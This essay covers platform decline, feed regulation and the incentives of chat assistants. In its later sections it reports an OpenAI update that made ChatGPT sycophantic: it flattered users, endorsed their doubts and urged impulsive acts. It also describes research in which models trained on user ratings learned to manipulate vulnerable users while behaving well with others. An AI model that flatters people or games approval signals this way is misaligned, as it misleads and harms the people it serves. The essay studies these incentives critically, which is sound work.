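A company learns from long experiments how much its users will tolerate. Cory Doctorow argues that platforms use this knowledge in predictable stages. In a 2023 essay on TikTok and a 2025 book, *Enshittification*, he describes platforms that first treat users well, often at a loss, until the users find it hard to leave. The platform then makes things worse for users to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers also depend on the platform, it takes most of the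 value for itself.

If a platform's objectives are written as a weighted formula, Doctorow is describing weights that change over the platform's life. He attributes the change to opportunity rather than worse managers. Four things once restrained companies: competitors, regulators, tools that let people modify or leave a service, and employees who refused to do harm. He argues that each has weakened. Software also lets a company adjust prices and rankings constantly, which he calls "twiddling".

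If his account is right, users should see more advertisements as a platform moves against them, and advertisers should pay more for the same results when it moves against them too. Meta's annual results provide a partial test.

| Year | Advertisements shown | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +18% | −16% |
| 2023 | +28% | −9% |
| 2024 | +11% | +10% |
| 2025 | +12% | +9% |

These figures, multiplied together, mean that Meta showed about 88% more advertisements in 2025 than in 2021, at an average price about 8% lower. The number of people using its apps each day grew by about 27%, so each person saw nearly 50% more advertisements on average. This increase fits Doctorow's second stage, though part of it came from people spending longer in the apps. The price rises since 2024 might mark the start of the third stage, but advertisers may be paying more because better targeting brings them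 more sales. The price per sale would distinguish these explanations better than the price per advertisement.

Amazon fits the third stage better. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against Amazon's market power, estimated that the company took 19% of independent sellers' revenue in 2014 and 45% in early 2023, counting advertising, commissions and delivery. Delivery is a service sellers would otherwise buy elsewhere, so the increase overstates how much worse off they are.

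The evidence on quality is more mixed. Google already dominated search when it halved its advertisements on phones, the opposite of what the stages would predict. More advertisements may not harm users much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people barely changed their time on Facebook when most advertisements disappeared, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people valued the site about as much with them as without. These results explain why a company can show more advertisements without losing much of its users' time, but they don't cover other kinds of decline, such as irrelevant search results or scams.

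### Other reasons a service might get worse

A maturing market would produce much of the same pattern. While a platform's audience grows by 20% a year, its revenue can grow at the same rate with no change to the product. When audience growth slows to 3%, keeping revenue growth at 20% requires 16.5% more revenue from each user (1.20/1.03 = 1.165), which has to come from longer visits, more advertisements or higher prices. Doctorow could accept this and still argue that only a company whose users can't easily leave will get away with it. The two explanations differ on mature platforms with strong rivals, which should still treat their users well if Doctorow is right.

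Short video complicates that test, because competition has changed feeds in ways that many people dislike. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for users' time. He noted that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. People who joined to see those posts may reasonably think the service has got worse. But Meta filled their feeds with strangers' videos in response to a rival, so more competition might not bring back friends' posts.

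Meta's new short videos also carried fewer and cheaper ads at first, which helps explain why ad prices fell in 2022 and 2023. Apple's limits on tracking also lowered prices by making ads less effective. A company that earns less from each ad has a reason to show more of them. Privacy rules can therefore increase the number of ads users see, even though they protect users' privacy, whereas Doctorow mostly treats regulation as a restraint on platforms' decline.

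These explanations can all be partly true. Telling them apart would require a record of how each company's exchange rates between objectives changed, ideally on the same platform before and after users gained an easy way to leave.

### European law: options and risks

Governments can also set limits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their ranking systems, and the largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Act doesn't specify what platforms should maximise, and the alternative feed needn't be chronological. A list of the most popular posts in the country would qualify, though it could still favour whatever draws the most clicks.

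Letting people leave a profiled feed does little if the company can keep switching them back. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta, which had been doing this. The court ordered Meta to save people's choice and to make the option easier to find.

The act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from the design of their services, including risks to mental health. This requirement comes closer to limiting what platforms optimise for. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the act through addictive design, citing endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested screen-time breaks, including at night, and changes to the ranking system. TikTok rejected the findings and could respond before any final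 decision.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta on its 2025 figures. A company that cared only about profit would compare the expected fine with the cost of complying. If compliance would cost $3 billion a year and the company estimated a 10% chance each year of the maximum fine, it would save money by breaking the rule, unless the regulator could also order it to change the product.

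The European Commission planned to propose another law, the Digital Fairness Act, in the last quarter of 2026, which would cover addictive design among other subjects. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it, so it would not bind platforms for some time.

### Australia's draft duty of care

In September 2026, Australia was consulting on a draft Digital Duty of Care bill that deals with ranking more directly. Press accounts differ on whether feeds would be ranked by default. Constantin describes a duty to prompt users to turn ranking off, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes feeds that would be chronological unless users opted into ranking.

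Whether users are prompted to switch to chronological order or get it by default could matter more than the choice of feed. Suppose people use Instagram half as much in chronological order, the largest fall that Adam Mosseri has mentioned. If a prompt leads 10% of users to switch, total use falls by 5%. If chronological order is the default and 70% never change it, total use falls by 35%, seven times as much.

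Hutchinson suggests that a fall in time spent on the platforms would hurt them but might benefit society. Constantin points out that Meta has presented extra time on Instagram as a success and credited it to its AI, while Mosseri warns of reduced time. The two statements are consistent if time spent is a sign of value, as Meta maintains, but the bill's supporters assume the opposite.

A national rule could help test these assumptions, because it would change the feeds of users, their friends and creators at the same time. Researchers could compare Australia with New Zealand before and after the change, and ask people in both countries how satisfied they were. They could also measure whether brands posted more or less.

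## What chat assistants are optimised for

Rules about the order of posts don't apply to chat assistants, which write a new answer to each question instead of choosing among other people's posts. The largest, OpenAI's ChatGPT, has more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI trains the model to write answers that score well, and judges new versions partly by how often people come back. The company earns money from subscriptions and, since February 2026, from advertisements.

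### From ratings to a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves.

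The reward weights used to train an assistant resemble a feed's scoring formula, but engineers can change a feed's weights overnight, whereas reward weights take effect during training and nobody can read them off the finished model. An assistant can also write new material, such as flattery suited to the person asking, while a feed can only promote what somebody has posted.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it on standard sets of questions, checks its safety and asks experienced staff to talk to it, a step the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then runs a small A/B test, recording thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

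### The update that won its A/B test

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies that term to AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

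The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

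An invented case shows how that can happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business idea, and training scores each answer by

reward = (1 − λ) × quality + λ × chance of a thumbs-up

| Answer | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward at λ = 0.15 | Reward at λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.755** | 0.665 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.560 | **0.680** |

The answers tie when λ is about 0.43. Suppose three changes each moved 15% of the total weight from quality to approval. The frank answer would stay ahead after one or two of them, but all three together would make training favour flattery, so a company that tested each change separately would miss the problem.

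The A/B test did not reveal the problem because users liked the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that people in the test preferred the new model's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

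OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some said the model felt slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Either way, managers trusted the favourable numbers over their specialists' doubts. They withdrew the model within days, after users complained publicly, perhaps as much from embarrassment as from concern for users.

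The company restored its March version, which had gains in science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But Altman, its chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered flattery an industry-wide problem, and that fully solving it would probably require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models.

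### Does training on approval produce flattery?

OpenAI's explanation rests on one release in which several things changed at once. In work presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else. As in Carroll's earlier work on feeds, the simulation shows that an incentive exists but doesn't measure how often real assistants act on it.

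In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

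Participants reported their intentions right after a conversation, so the experiments don't show whether their relationships suffered. Some may also have been in the right in their conflict. But the results give a company good reason to distrust ratings and return visits as measures of the quality of personal advice, because both would favour the version of the assistant that made users less willing to make amends.

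A/B tests also average over everyone, which hides serious harm to a few. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. In a test with 10,000 people in each group, that would be about seven people per group. If a new version raised the number to 14, chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI also wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress when it released the April update. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

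### Return visits as the measure of success

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI added that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that it expects people who benefit to subscribe.

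For a tool, return visits are a better measure of usefulness than minutes spent. Someone who gets an answer in two minutes and comes back next week has probably been served better than someone who needed an hour. But the sycophantic April update had also done well on daily returns, and three months later OpenAI was still treating return visits as evidence of usefulness. It said it had changed how it uses feedback and was developing better measures of long-term usefulness, but did not describe them.

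That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and more likely to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

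This target shows that daily use was a goal for staff as well as a sign of quality that managers watched. It is consistent with OpenAI's statement about time spent, since a company can gain daily users without lengthening their visits. But OpenAI's own month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a reason for caution about that goal. The study had 981 people use ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people used it more, but heavy use would still be a poor sign that the product was helping.

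OpenAI's release of GPT-5 is better evidence than its retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 that the company would accept some dissatisfaction to make ChatGPT safer. Users protested the retirement, but only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026), so OpenAI had little usage to lose.

### Advertisements beside the answers

In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort. By late 2025 OpenAI was preparing to sell advertisements, although Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told staff that December to delay the work and concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The company announced its advertising plans the next month, on 16 January, and began testing in the United States on 9 February.

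OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also promised that the company would put users' trust and experience before revenue and would not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Advertisements appear in the free version and in Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not in more expensive plans. During the test, OpenAI did not show them to users it believed to be under 18 or near conversations about health or politics.

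OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. People on the free plan can opt out, but then get fewer free messages each day. In March the company reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures.

By the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most campaigns by then were charged by the click or used bids optimised for outcomes such as sales. Advertisers could send OpenAI records of what people did on the advertisers' websites. Wernerfelt and colleagues had measured the value of this kind of outside data to Meta's advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*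 (2026) reports that the annual rate reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last.

These sums are still small for OpenAI, which expected about $35 billion in total revenue in 2026. Spread over a billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is about 17 cents per user per month, compared with the $3.18 that Facebook earned in 2022. One new Go subscriber brings in as much as advertising to 48 average users. The average includes people who see no advertisements, so the true gap is smaller. But OpenAI still has more to lose than Facebook did from driving away potential subscribers.

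Advertising can influence a chat assistant's answers even when advertisers are kept away from them. A model that ends each answer with another question, such as whether the user would like to compare prices, creates more places for advertisements even if it has no information about them. If managers see advertising revenue in A/B test results, they may favour that model without meaning to. Outsiders could test for this by asking the same questions on free and paid accounts and comparing the number of follow-up questions and product mentions.

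### Rivals with and without advertisements

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, remains ad-free, while Google has put advertisements in its generative search products. In February 2026 Anthropic bought Super Bowl advertisements that attacked OpenAI's decision to sell advertising.

The choice between advertising and subscriptions changes what an extra message is worth to the company. Suppose answering a message costs two cents. If the company earns three cents from an advertisement beside each answer, it makes a one-cent profit on each extra message. If a subscriber pays $20 a month instead, the company keeps $16 when she sends 200 messages and only $8 when she sends 600. As in Ichihashi and Kim's model, a fixed fee removes the reward for extra use, but here each extra message also reduces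 the company's profit.

However, a subscription company still needs people to renew, and Cheng's experiments suggest that flattery makes people more willing to come back. Anthropic still has this conflict of interest, although its policy removes another. Google has a different conflict, because a complete answer may save someone several searches that could each have carried advertisements. Ben Gomes warned of the same conflict at Google in 2019.

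### When an advertisement pays

Zhang and colleagues model a single "generative engine", a service that writes answers instead of listing links. When a non-subscriber asks a question, the service decides whether to include an advertisement in the answer. The user then reads the answer or turns to an alternative. Reading ad-free answers makes her more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while reading answers with advertisements makes her more likely to leave. Subscribers pay for ever and see no advertisements.

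The cost of producing the answer is the same either way, so the engine should include the advertisement when

R × P(she reads the answer with the ad) ≥ β × (F₁ − F₀)

R is the advertising revenue if she reads the answer. F₁ is the expected future profit from her after an ad-free answer, F₀ is the expected future profit from her after an answer with an advertisement, and β is how much the company values the next period relative to this one.

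Suppose R is five cents and she has a 60% chance of reading the answer, so the advertisement is worth three cents. If an ad-free answer raises her chance of subscribing by 0.05 percentage points, and a subscriber is worth $80, then F₁ − F₀ is four cents. With β at 0.95, the right-hand side is 3.8 cents, which is more than the advertisement is worth, so the engine should leave it out. The engine should include the advertisement only if R is at least about 6.3 cents.

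The researchers also simulated 300 users over 20 periods in different markets. The table gives the engine's total payoff, in arbitrary units.

| Market | Best policy | Always ads | Never ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who mind advertisements | **9.19** | 1.40 | 8.42 |
| Users who tolerate them | **3.65** | 1.41 | 2.27 |
| Advertisements that pay well | **3.85** | 1.83 | 2.34 |
| Advertisements that pay badly | **7.22** | 0.82 | 7.04 |
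| Answers that cost more to produce | **5.13** | 1.36 | 3.62 |

In every case, never showing advertisements beats always showing them, but the assumptions favour that result. Under the best policy, between 43% and 95% of the simulated users subscribe, whereas most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The third and fourth rows are also puzzling because the company earns less when one of its options pays more, which shouldn't happen if it chooses well. This is probably because the number that sets advertising revenue in the simulation also affects how readily people read the answers.

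Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger rivals lead an engine to favour ad-free answers. Part of this follows from the model, because fewer people read the answers with advertisements when rivals are stronger, so revenue from them falls. The rest depends on the assumption that ad-free answers become relatively more valuable for the future as rivals improve. The rivals in the model also don't choose their own policies, so it can't show what would happen if they all sold advertisements.

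An appendix asks when the most profitable choice is also the best for the company and its users together. The researchers prove that the two choices agree whenever the difference in profit between them is greater than

2U + (2β / (1 − β)) × max(U, D)

where U is the largest benefit or loss a user can get from one answer, and D is the largest benefit or loss to a subscriber in one period. They interpret this to mean that disagreement arises only when the company is nearly indifferent. But if U and D are both one cent and β is 0.95, the threshold is 2 + 38 = 40 cents. In the example above, the difference in profit was 0.8 cents, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The two choices may still agree, but the proof leaves plenty of room for a conflict between revenue and welfare.

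In the model, every ad-free answer that someone reads also counts as progress towards a subscription. A flattering answer would count as much as an accurate one, or more if people were more likely to read it.

### Feeds that use language models

Feeds and assistants are becoming less distinct. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's 2025 update brought Grok into moderating and labelling posts as well as ranking them. They also quote Zuckerberg, who told investors on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was working to merge language models with the systems that recommend posts and choose advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

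A merged system could interpret a request such as "show me less politics" more accurately than a system that has to infer that preference from clicks. It could also use what people tell an assistant in confidence to choose what they see next. If the system writes posts as well as ranking them, it will no longer depend on creators to discover what earns a high score. Outsiders would then need to know the reward signals used in training, as well as any weights in the scoring formula, to tell what the system is optimised for.
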